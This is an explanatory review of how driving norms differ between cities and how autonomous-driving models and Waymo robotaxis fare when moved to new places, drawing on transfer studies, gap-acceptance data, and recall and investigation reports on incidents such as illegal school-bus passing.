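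The 16 types reportedly carried over to unseen cities better than the four city models did, but the figures for unseen cities cover only the types, so it is hard to tell how much better they were. On a scale of 0 to 100, leaving a city out of the training data lowered the planner's score there by 0.04 points in Las Vegas, 0.08 in Singapore, 0.21 in Boston and 0.40 in Pittsburgh. With all four cities in the training data, the types had only a small advantage over the city models, scoring 93.49 against 93.28 on the main test and 78.87 against 78.02 on a harder one.

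These losses might be larger on the road, because in the main tests the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model with the same fixed values in every city. Simulated cars in Boston therefore react exactly like those in Singapore, so a planner that wrongly predicts how Boston drivers behave would lose few points. In a second version, the other cars replay the recorded movements of local drivers, and the losses ranged from 0.06 to 0.79 points, again largest in Pittsburgh. The Intelligent Driver Model also covers only the response to the car ahead, so none of the 16 types could include the Pittsburgh left.

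Even so, the result fits the idea that driving varies widely within a city. Vasudevan and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a Boston driver may tailgate in town but keep a longer distance on the highway. Some of the 16 types may therefore reflect the kind of road or the level of traffic more than the kind of driver.

Drivers within a city also differ. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) fitted the same formula to individual drivers in that city, using 2,100 car-following periods, then tested each driver's values on the others. Five of these simulations ended in collisions. For ordinary following, a car may learn more from watching nearby drivers for a few seconds than from knowing which city it is in.

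### Lane changes in Pittsburgh and New Delhi

Chandra and colleagues compared driving in Pittsburgh, Beijing, New Delhi and Singapore using StylePredict, which treats each vehicle as a point in a network and links it to nearby vehicles. It identifies speeding when a vehicle quickly gains links to new, slower vehicles. It identifies overtaking, sudden lane changes and weaving when a vehicle moves towards or away from the centre of the traffic.

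In Pittsburgh, speeding made up 83% of aggressive manoeuvres and sudden lane changes the other 17%. In New Delhi, speeding, overtaking and sudden lane changes made up 27% each, and weaving 18%. These differences may not be reliable, because the percentages could come from as few as six manoeuvres in Pittsburgh (five and one) and eleven in New Delhi (three, three, three and two).

Chandra and colleagues attribute the contrast mostly to traffic. Drivers have more room to speed on emptier roads, and the motorcycles and three-wheelers common in New Delhi can move sideways through gaps too small for a car. A driver from Pittsburgh might well weave through traffic too if they rode a scooter in New Delhi.

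The comparison also relies partly on how closely StylePredict's timing of each manoeuvre matched that of human viewers. For weaving, the average difference was 0.06 seconds in India and 1.28 seconds in Singapore. These figures show how easy weaving was to time in each place, which is a poor guide to how often drivers weave.

### A worldwide list of driving cues

Dong and colleagues cover many more countries in their 2024 review of implicit cues, including several cues that trajectories don't capture. They report that drivers on main roads in China commonly slow down to let side-road traffic in, although they have the right of way, and that North American drivers seldom do. On motorway slip roads, drivers in Britain expect the joining car to speed up, while drivers in Germany clearly prefer it to slow down. A robotaxi that sped up when other drivers expected it to slow down could cause a crash.

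The review's sources are uneven. The entries on honking in India, China and Egypt rely partly on personal blogs. The table of gestures lists the "shaka" as a Japanese wave of thanks, but it is the same Hawaiian sign that appears under the United States as "Hang Loose". Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little research on lights and gestures, and that existing comparisons rely mainly on questionnaires, surveys and simulators. Some of the contrasts also reflect written law. Drivers in Germany and the Nordic countries stay off the horn partly because the law allows it only as a warning.

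The review is most useful as a list of claims to test. Its claim about Chinese main-road drivers would be easy to check against the INTERACTION roundabout recordings, by measuring how often drivers already in the roundabout slow down for a car waiting to enter. The Chinese recording is short, so this check could detect only a large difference.

### How much drivers vary within one place

Differences between cities mean little unless they are larger than the differences between junctions in the same city. In Milwaukee, Wisconsin, Schneider, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2019) observed 20 junctions where the main road had two lanes, a speed limit of 25 or 30 mph, and no signals or stop signs. Drivers yielded to waiting pedestrians in 60 of 364 cases, or 16%, but at one junction the rate was 60%, even though the law and the type of road were much the same at all 20.

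Pedestrian behavior accounts for some of this variation. Shaon, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration of Pedestrian Assertiveness and Its Association with Driver Yielding Behavior*, filmed one crosswalk in Madison and one in Milwaukee. Drivers yielded to 71% of the most assertive pedestrians, 30% of the middle group and 3% of the least assertive. Some people may have stepped forward because a car was already slowing, so assertiveness may not explain the whole gap. Still, if pedestrians in one city hang back more than in another, drivers in the first city will look less willing to yield.

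Gap acceptance shows the same pattern. For *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) used drones to record about 53,000 road users at six signalised junctions in four Chinese cities. They measured the gaps that turning drivers accepted in oncoming traffic.

| Junction | Median accepted gap |
|---|---|
| Changchun | 3.60 s |
| Xi'an | 4.60 s |
| Tianjin | 5.10 s |
| Chongqing, first | 6.40 s |
| Chongqing, second | 5.00 s |
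| Chongqing, third | 7.55 s |

The three junctions in Chongqing differ by up to 2.55 seconds, while the junctions in the other three cities differ by at most 1.5 seconds. Footage from only the second Chongqing junction would have put the city's drivers close to Tianjin's, while footage from only the third would have made them look exceptionally cautious. The samples at the first and third junctions were small, and the figures leave out gaps that drivers refused. Li and colleagues conclude that gap acceptance is "entangled with topology, visibility, and available maneuver space".

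Swiss and Danish estimates of critical gaps at double-lane roundabouts can be compared more consistently, because both come from studies that used maximum likelihood. *Gap-accepteance parameters for roundabouts* (Giuffrè, Granà and Tumminello, 2015) includes both in its review of estimates from several countries. The Swiss estimates, from 15 roundabouts, ranged from 3.22 to 4.33 seconds. The Danish estimates, all from one roundabout in Copenhagen, ranged from 3.68 to 4.68 seconds depending on the lane and the traffic. The ranges overlap so much that a critical gap of 4 seconds could come from either country.

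St-Aubin, Saunier and colleagues (2017) compared several roundabouts in Québec with several in Sweden in *Microscopic road safety comparison between Canadian and Swedish roundabout driver behaviour*, and the results show some sign of a national difference. Times to collision were about 0.29 seconds longer at the Swedish sites after allowing for other measured differences. This is better evidence than a single pair of roundabouts would give, but it concerns safety margins between countries, and an unwritten norm is only one possible explanation.

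### A recording that could settle the question

A convincing test would compare cities that share a traffic code. Pittsburgh and Philadelphia, for example, are both in Pennsylvania, so state law would not explain a difference in how often drivers allow an early left turn. Researchers would compare junctions with the same number of lanes, the same signal phases and similar views of oncoming traffic, at matching speeds and traffic volumes. They would also record which gaps drivers refused and who had the right of way.

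The number of junctions filmed matters more than the hours of video. The spread of the Swiss estimates suggests that critical gaps at roundabouts in one country have a standard deviation of around 0.3 seconds. If researchers filmed one roundabout in each of two cities, the measured gaps could easily differ by up to 0.9 seconds even if drivers in both cities had identical habits. With 20 roundabouts in each city, that margin would shrink to about 0.2 seconds.

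*Large-Scale Microscopic Traffic Behaviour and Safety Analysis of Québec Roundabout Design* covered more than 80,000 vehicles at 20 roundabouts in one province, so recording on this scale is feasible. A comparison of two cities would need roughly twice as many sites.

Researchers would need street-level cameras to record waves and headlight flashes, and microphones to record horns. They should then show the clips to drivers from each city and ask what the other driver ought to do next. Dong and colleagues propose a similar method, in which people from different countries judge a shared set of recordings. If Pittsburgh drivers expected the oncoming car to wait and Philadelphia drivers didn't, at otherwise similar junctions, that would be good evidence of a local norm that isn't on any map.

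## What driving models lose when they change city

Researchers often test how well a driving model works in a new city by zero-shot transfer, which means training it in one place and running it in another without further training. Its scores usually fall, sometimes by more than half. To study norms, researchers need to separate the loss caused by unfamiliar local customs from the loss caused by differences in the roads, the camera images or the data.

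### Path error and collision rate

Most of these tests compare the model's plan with what a recorded driver did next. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the driver's path, typically over the following three seconds. The collision rate is the share of plans that would hit another road user. In an open-loop test, the recording continues unchanged regardless of the model's plan, while in a closed-loop test the model's actions affect what happens next.

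Neither measure shows whether a model follows a norm. Suppose a recorded driver goes through a junction at a steady 8 m/s while another car waits to turn. One model brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to let that car go. Another keeps its speed for a second, then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. Averaged over one, two and three seconds, the first model is 4.7 metres from the recorded driver's position and the second is 4.6 metres from it. Neither hits anything, so they score almost the same. A model that kept going at 8 m/s would score perfectly, even in a city where most drivers would have yielded.

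Averages also hide errors in rare decisions. If a model has to choose a gap in 2% of scenes, chooses differently from local drivers in 30% of those, and ends up 5 metres off each time, its average path error rises by only 3 centimetres.

A model can have a low path error without using its camera images, in which case it would miss a wave from another driver. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, trained planners that take camera images and text. When the text included the speeds of the car and the one ahead, and the distance between them, replacing every image with plain grey changed the error by less than 1%.

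### From Las Vegas to three other cities

Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver, an imitation model, only on nuPlan recordings from Las Vegas, then scored it on a scale from 0 to 1 in all four nuPlan cities.

| City | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars replayed | Closed-loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
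| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

On average, scores in the three unfamiliar cities were 53.8% lower than in Las Vegas in the open-loop test, and 35.1% and 41.5% lower in the two closed-loop tests. Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the especially poor result in Singapore to left-hand traffic. This may only partly explain it, since mirroring Singapore's streets barely helped the Boston model that Wang and colleagues tested for NOMAD.

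Among the American cities, the model lost 12% of its score in Boston and 44% in Pittsburgh when other cars could react. The score doesn't measure who went first at a junction, so it doesn't show whether the Pittsburgh left contributed to the larger loss. The closed-loop score is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort. It drops to zero if the car leaves the road, and to half or zero if it causes a collision or drives in oncoming lanes. A car that stopped to let another driver turn could lose points for progress, because the score doesn't reward yielding.

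A planner with no knowledge of local custom can also do well on this score. In the main nuPlan comparison, a simple program that stays in the centre of its lane and follows the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.76 with reacting traffic, while UrbanDriver scored 0.67. The reacting cars use a similar formula, which may have given the program an unfair advantage, but it also scored higher, 0.73 to 0.68, when the other cars replayed recorded movements.

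### Separating the city from the data

Comparisons between datasets involve more differences than a change of city. In 2024, Feng, Bahari and colleagues combined nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a single framework, *UniTraj*, and tested three models that predict vehicles' paths. Accuracy dropped significantly on datasets a model had not trained on, but larger and more varied training data improved it substantially. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization in Zero-Label JEPA Driving* (2026) also favours variety, as its title states.

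The three datasets in UniTraj cover different places, but they also differ in map resolution and in how they label the road. A common file format can't remove all of these differences, so a drop in a model's performance between datasets doesn't measure how differently people drive.

Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, made a cleaner comparison. They split each dataset by city, kept the planner's design fixed, and varied only how its image-processing component was pretrained. Planners with a component pretrained on labelled photographs performed much worse in a new city, particularly where driving conventions changed. Features learned from unlabelled images transferred consistently better. Neither kind of pretraining teaches a model when local drivers yield, so the part of the drop in performance that better features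 prevented was probably due to difficulty interpreting the images.

### Boston and Singapore with RoCA

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested two planners, VAD-T and SparseDrive-S, that plan a path directly from camera images. The nuScenes dataset contains recordings from Boston and Singapore, so they could change city without changing dataset.

RoCA stores about 7,000 paths driven by people, sorted into 112 groups of similar manoeuvres. For a new scene, it estimates a path from the stored examples that match best, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives the estimate's uncertainty. During training, the planner learns to match both these estimates and the paths of the recorded drivers. In a new city, RoCA can adapt the planner using recorded paths as well as its own estimates, or using the estimates alone if only images are available.

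The table shows the results of moving driving models from Boston to Singapore. Each pair of figures gives the average path error over three seconds and the collision rate.

| Planner and training | All scenes | Turning scenes |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-T, Boston only | 1.25 m, 0.43% | 1.63 m, 0.48% |
| VAD-T with RoCA, Boston only | 1.18 m, 0.21% | 1.24 m, 0.26% |
| VAD-T with RoCA, adapted on Singapore images | 1.03 m, 0.19% | 1.04 m, 0.23% |
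| VAD-T, ordinary retraining on Singapore paths | 1.19 m, 0.26% | 1.40 m, 0.27% |
| VAD-T with RoCA, adapted on Singapore paths | 0.95 m, 0.18% | 0.90 m, 0.20% |
| SparseDrive-S, Boston only | 0.90 m, 0.17% | 1.06 m, 0.28% |
| SparseDrive-S with RoCA, Boston only | 0.79 m, 0.15% | 0.94 m, 0.19% |
| SparseDrive-S with RoCA, adapted on Singapore images | 0.71 m, 0.13% | 0.80 m, 0.10% |
| SparseDrive-S, ordinary retraining on Singapore paths | 0.54 m, 0.11% | 0.79 m, 0.20% |
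| SparseDrive-S with RoCA, adapted on Singapore paths | 0.49 m, 0.10% | 0.70 m, 0.09% |

RoCA halved VAD-T's collision rate across all scenes before the planner was trained on any Singapore data, so avoiding those collisions did not require knowledge of local norms. Adapting the planner on Singapore images alone helped further, although the paths it was trained to copy came from a system trained on Boston data. These two steps account for 94% of the total fall in VAD-T's collision rate and 74% of the fall in its path error.

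Local driving mattered more for SparseDrive-S. About half of its improvement on each measure appeared only when it could learn from recorded Singapore paths. Those paths reflect whatever norms Singapore drivers follow, but also how to turn when traffic keeps left and how fast people drive on each kind of road. The study does not separate these influences.

Results were similar for transfer from Singapore to Boston. With recorded Boston paths, RoCA reduced VAD-T's path error from 1.16 to 0.89 metres and SparseDrive-S's from 1.01 to 0.51 metres.

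The turning scenes should be more informative about norms, because turning drivers often have to negotiate with others. But the full set contains only 689 of them across both cities, so a collision rate of 0.48% in the Singapore portion means about three collisions at most. The paper's turning figures for transfer to Boston are identical to its figures for all scenes, which looks like a copying mistake.

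A planner may not need many local examples to adapt to a new city. Yasarla and colleagues adapted SparseDrive-S on 15% of the Singapore training scenes, choosing those where RoCA was least certain. This reduced the path error to 0.56 metres and achieved about 83% of the improvement from using all the scenes. It would be useful to know whether the uncertain scenes involved negotiation or just unusual roads.

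### What a "city gap" can contain

Cui and colleagues moved three small vision-language models, which process both images and text, from Boston to Singapore and from Pittsburgh to Miami. They defined the city gap as the average path error in the new city minus the error in the original one. To make the models use the images, they removed speeds and distances from the text and provided three consecutive front-camera frames. Replacing those frames with grey images then raised the error by 172% to 442%.

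In one Miami scene, a model without adaptation ended up 31.1 metres from the recorded driver after three seconds. The model had been trained on nuScenes, where the y-axis points forward, but the Miami recordings come from Argoverse 2, where the x-axis does. It therefore planned a path about 15 metres sideways instead of 27 metres forward. Swapping the axes would have fixed most of the error, so most of it doesn't reflect how people drive in Miami. Cui and colleagues picked this scene partly because their repair helped so much there, so it isn't typical. But errors this large in just one scene in ten would add about 3 metres to the average error at three seconds.

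Their repair method, MoLaRx, looks for the parts of the model where the change of city has the most effect:

1. Pair 100 scenes from the new city with similar scenes from the original one, matching the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed.
2. Run the model on both scenes in a pair. At one layer of the network at a time, copy the internal values for the images from the original-city run into the new-city run, and do the same separately for the text.
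3. Measure how far each copy moves the planned path, and average the result over all the pairs.
4. In layers where copying the image values has a large effect, train the model to represent images from both cities alike. In other layers where copying the text values does, retrain a small set of added weights on driving from the original city. Leave the remaining layers alone.

The method uses images from the new city but no recorded paths, so a model can't use it to learn when Singapore drivers yield. The table shows the average path error in metres before and after repair. The original-city errors can be calculated from the other two columns.

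| Model and transfer | Error in original city | Error in new city | City gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL, Boston to Singapore | 1.96 → 1.10 | 4.51 → 4.25 | 2.55 → 3.15 |
| Qwen2-VL, Boston to Singapore | 2.17 → 1.73 | 5.02 → 4.63 | 2.85 → 2.91 |
| PaliGemma2, Boston to Singapore | 1.82 → 1.85 | 4.45 → 4.19 | 2.63 → 2.34 |
| LFM2-VL, Pittsburgh to Miami | 1.87 → 2.54 | 5.12 → 4.42 | 3.25 → 1.88 |
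| Qwen2-VL, Pittsburgh to Miami | 1.81 → 3.73 | 4.95 → 4.98 | 3.14 → 1.25 |
| PaliGemma2, Pittsburgh to Miami | 2.40 → 2.40 | 4.72 → 4.51 | 2.32 → 2.11 |

The gap between a model's errors in two cities is a poor guide to how well it drives. LFM2-VL improved in both Boston and Singapore, but its gap grew because it improved more in Boston. Qwen2-VL's gap between Pittsburgh and Miami shrank by 60% because its error doubled in Pittsburgh while it did only slightly worse in Miami. One of the comparison methods had smaller gaps than MoLaRx in all six cases, but only because it made the models much worse, raising their errors in the new cities to between 8 and 10 metres.

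MoLaRx's average error in the new city was 0.015 to 0.130 metres lower than that of the next-best adaptation method. It also trained 50% to 60% fewer weights than a standard method that adapts every layer. The paper lists the repaired Qwen2-VL's error in Miami as 4.98 metres in one table and 4.2 metres in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When Cui and colleagues reversed the direction of transfer and repeated the full training with LFM2-VL, the repaired model's error in Boston was 4.28 metres, slightly worse than the 4.10 metres without adaptation.

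The size of the loss also depends heavily on the test set-up, not only on how differently people drive in the two cities. In the paper's introduction, error rises by 653% from Boston to Singapore, from 0.15 to 1.13 metres. In the main results, LFM2-VL's error rises by 130% between the same cities.

### A pedestrian in more courteous traffic

The closest test of a changed norm involves a simulated pedestrian instead of a car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained by trial and error to cross streets in the driving simulator CARLA. Every 0.3 seconds, the model chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back, based on imprecise estimates of the position and speed of nearby cars. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side, loses 120 if a car hits it, and loses fewer points for delay, near misses, running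 and stepping back.

The researchers trained the model with cars that did not yield to pedestrians but still stopped for traffic lights and queues. The model crossed successfully in 82.3% of 10,000 attempts, ran out of time in 10.2% and was in a collision in 7.5%.

The researchers then moved the model to traffic in which drivers yielded much more. It had few collisions even before further training, so it would have passed a test based on safety alone. After further training there, it walked more and ran less. It also hesitated, stepped back and turned back less, and was less likely to cross in stages. The model had evidently been more cautious than the new traffic required. The researchers conclude that tests of transfer should measure changes in the style of behaviour as well as collisions and successful crossings.

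However, the new traffic was also slower and less dense, and this, rather than the drivers' courtesy, may be why the model learned to walk more confidently. Extra training might have helped too. When the researchers moved the original model to a new map with similar traffic, its success rate was 82.1% at first and 86.3% after further training, higher than on the map where it started. They also built the courteous traffic themselves, so it doesn't represent the drivers of any particular city.

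### The missing experiment

Researchers do not seem to have published a test that changes only the traffic norm. Even the effect of new road layouts on closed-loop planners has been little studied, according to *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

It would be easiest to start in a simulator, where researchers could build two versions of one city with the same map, speed limits, traffic lights and number of cars. Oncoming drivers would let the first left-turning car go at half of green lights in one version and at one in twenty in the other. Yielding changes how queues build up, so the researchers would have to adjust the flow of cars to keep density equal.

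The researchers would then train one model in each version and test both models in both versions. Within each version, the norm's contribution to the loss would be the difference in performance between the model trained there and the one trained in the other. Both models would need the same amount of training, and the researchers would have to repeat the runs to rule out chance.

The simulated drivers in each version would have to follow that version's norm, whereas those in AdaptiveDriver's main tests drove the same way in every city.

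The test should score the decisions themselves. Researchers could compare each model's critical gap with that of the simulated drivers. They could also count how often each model yields when it doesn't have to, and how often it goes when another driver invites it to.

In a small test on 100 real recordings of unusual driving scenarios from Germany, Cui and colleagues checked whether a model's plan was closer to an expert's path than to any of several wrong ones, such as driving at the wrong speed. The LFM2-VL model passed this check in 25% of scenarios without adaptation and 29% after repair. Researchers could test local norms the same way by giving each scene one path where the car yields and one where it goes, and asking local drivers which they would expect.

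## What failures of robotaxis in new cities show

Simulators leave out much of what happens on real streets, so the failures of robotaxis in service are a useful check. When a robotaxi breaks a traffic law in the United States, recall reports and accident investigations often describe what it did and sometimes why. These reports mostly concern written rules, so they are less useful for studying unwritten norms. In the best-documented failure, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, where the company had begun service only in 2025.

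### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and drove away along the other side. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

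The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to review footage from its own bus cameras. The district found that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The Robot Report notes that a student was still in the road during one of these passes.

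Waymo explains some of these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

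Getting out of a bus's way is normally considerate, but it is dangerous when the bus has stopped to let children cross. Tesla programmed its rolling stop on purpose, whereas this behaviour was an unintended result of combining a reasonable feature with a new way of predicting traffic.

Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault that made stopped or stopping cars drive on too early, so at least seven of the 19 Austin violations probably had another cause. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some cars that did not stop for the bus at all, which this fault would not easily explain.

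### Whether the correction worked

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, and that the district complained on 20 November of five violations since then. These five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because all 19 violations had happened by 14 November and Waymo was still installing the correction on some cars until the 17th.

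The later violations are harder to explain. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot and tested them with seven school buses for four hours, but two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. Another Waymo illegally passed a bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, saying its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

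On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In Austin, at most about a fifth of the 24 violations known by mid-January came after the correction, so NHTSA's count must include many incidents from later months or other places. The cars didn't necessarily get worse after the correction, because the period after it was probably much longer than the one before, and Waymo was expanding.

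*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. Schools were on summer holiday for much of that period, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness catches it. But Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so if the reply is accurate, the lack of citations is some evidence that Waymo's later changes worked.

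### The morning of 12 January 2026

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later incidents. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no median.

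1. An empty Waymo heading east stopped for the bus. No other vehicle had stopped for it yet.
2. Three human drivers heading west passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver, heading east, went past in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
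6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. There was no crash.

School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the NTSB's findings, which are preliminary and do not yet determine a probable cause. The assistant gave the car a clearly wrong answer, and the car then moved off. But the car had needed help to recognise flashing lights on a school bus in clear daylight, and Waymo's procedure allowed a car that had stopped correctly to move off after one wrong answer.

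The passing traffic may have contributed too. Software that infers from other vehicles' movements whether a road is open could take four passing cars as a sign that the bus's signals were off. nuPlan inferred the colour of traffic lights in much the same way. The assistant may also have seen the other cars pass. The NTSB does not discuss either possibility.

A difference in state law is a less likely explanation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but that the rules vary for wider roads. A company could therefore bring the wrong rule to Texas. But this car stopped without help, and the question it sent was about the bus's signals, not about who had to stop.

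### What Austin's drivers would have taught the car

Human drivers commit nearly all of these violations. The district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it began its current camera programme, and a little over 7,000 since. Waymo's 24 are about one in 300 of those. An association of state school-transport directors estimates from surveys that drivers across the United States illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year.

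This does not show that Waymo's cars are more careful around buses, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. An opinion article in School Transportation News calculates that one in four Waymo vehicles illegally passed a bus, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles, making Waymo about 65 times worse. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, since a robotaxi drives for much more of the day than a private car. If each robotaxi met ten times as many stopped buses, the ratio would fall to about 6.5. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates that Waymo is roughly ten times worse than human drivers. Waymo says it is better than human drivers around school buses.

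NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing number, how often each car met a stopped bus, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked whether the cars' approach to school buses varies by location, which would help show whether a change of city had anything to do with the failures.

Passing a stopped school bus is common in Austin, but there is little sign that it is a norm. Nothing in these reports suggests that drivers expect each other to pass or resent somebody who stops. Koopman notes that only about 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's cameras are caught again. That low rate points more to inattention or ignorance of the law than to a shared custom, although a fine can also discourage drivers from following a custom.

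A model that imitated Austin's drivers would probably stop for most school buses. Seven thousand illegal passes average about 14 per district bus. Even if they all happened in one 80-day school term, each bus would be passed illegally about once every six days, and it makes many stops in that time. The danger is that the model might learn exceptions, such as that drivers keep moving on a wide road like East Oltorf Street when other cars are already going past.

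### Failures in cities Waymo knows well

Waymo has driven in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area for years, and its cars have failed there too. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo began updating the cars in June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

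The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but Rivers reports three more incidents on 9 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles says three cars entered construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

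The department called Waymo's driverless freeway trips an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them in California. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

A second recall, filed the same day, concerned junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the cars for this problem on 6 November.

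Waymo has driven in Phoenix and the Bay Area for years, so inexperience with those places cannot explain its failures there. Inexperience with freeways might, since its driverless service started using them later than city streets. Construction can also change the layout of a familiar road overnight.

New software is another possible cause. Waymo says the school-bus fault first appeared in the software released on 20 August 2025. If so, cars could have behaved well in Austin in the spring and badly in the autumn without any change in the city or its drivers. The Los Angeles school district reported no documented incidents, but it may not have had Austin's means of detecting them. Investigators would need to compare violations per bus encounter across several cities, using the same release and similar cameras, to separate the effect of the city from that of the software.

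### The traffic break

One of the California incidents involves something close to an unwritten norm. A California Highway Patrol car may switch on its lights and weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to slow traffic before it reaches an accident or debris. Drivers call this a traffic break. Hogan had never heard of it before moving to California, but when he first saw one, he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A Waymo in the same situation tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder, until the police blocked it.

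Drivers are legally required to obey the police, so this isn't purely a matter of custom. But no sign explains the weaving, so drivers have to work out what it means from the lights, the patrol car's movement and other drivers staying back. I think the Waymo detected an obstacle and looked for a way around it, as it might with a slow lorry, but Waymo has not published an explanation.

A child's injury in Santa Monica, California, may also involve an informal expectation that drivers slow down near a school when children are around. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo seems to have assumed that the human driver would also have approached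 at 17 mph. A careful local driver might already have been going more slowly because children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at such times.

### Tesla's driver assistance in China

Tesla extended its driver assistance to city streets in China in February 2025. Unlike a robotaxi, the system requires a driver to supervise it. A month earlier, chief executive Elon Musk had told investors that bus lanes were one of the biggest difficulties there, because drivers may use them only at certain hours and are fined automatically if they enter at other times. He also said Tesla could not take its Chinese video out of the country for training, and had used publicly available videos of Chinese streets instead.

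Early users reported that cars entered bus and cycle lanes and ran red lights. These reports suggest that a general model needs some local information, but mostly about written rules, since the lanes have posted hours. Owners' videos tend to show the most striking mistakes, so they don't establish how often a car drove correctly.

### Sorting the failures by cause

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps as an interim remedy. The NTSB is also reviewing cases in Austin in which Waymo cars drove past lowered railway-crossing arms, and one in which a car drove the wrong way on a university campus.

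The table gives the most likely cause of each failure. "Wrong priority" means the software had the relevant information or rule but put something else first.

| Case | Most likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and Atlanta, autumn 2025: cars moved off while a bus was still stopped | Misread intentions of other vehicles, then wrong priority | Fairly high for the 12 citations Waymo linked to the fault; unknown for the others |
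| Austin, 12 January 2026: car passed a bus after asking for help | Remote human, possibly after a perception problem | High for the wrong answer, low for why the car had to ask |
| Austin, other violations after the correction | Unknown | No basis for a judgement |
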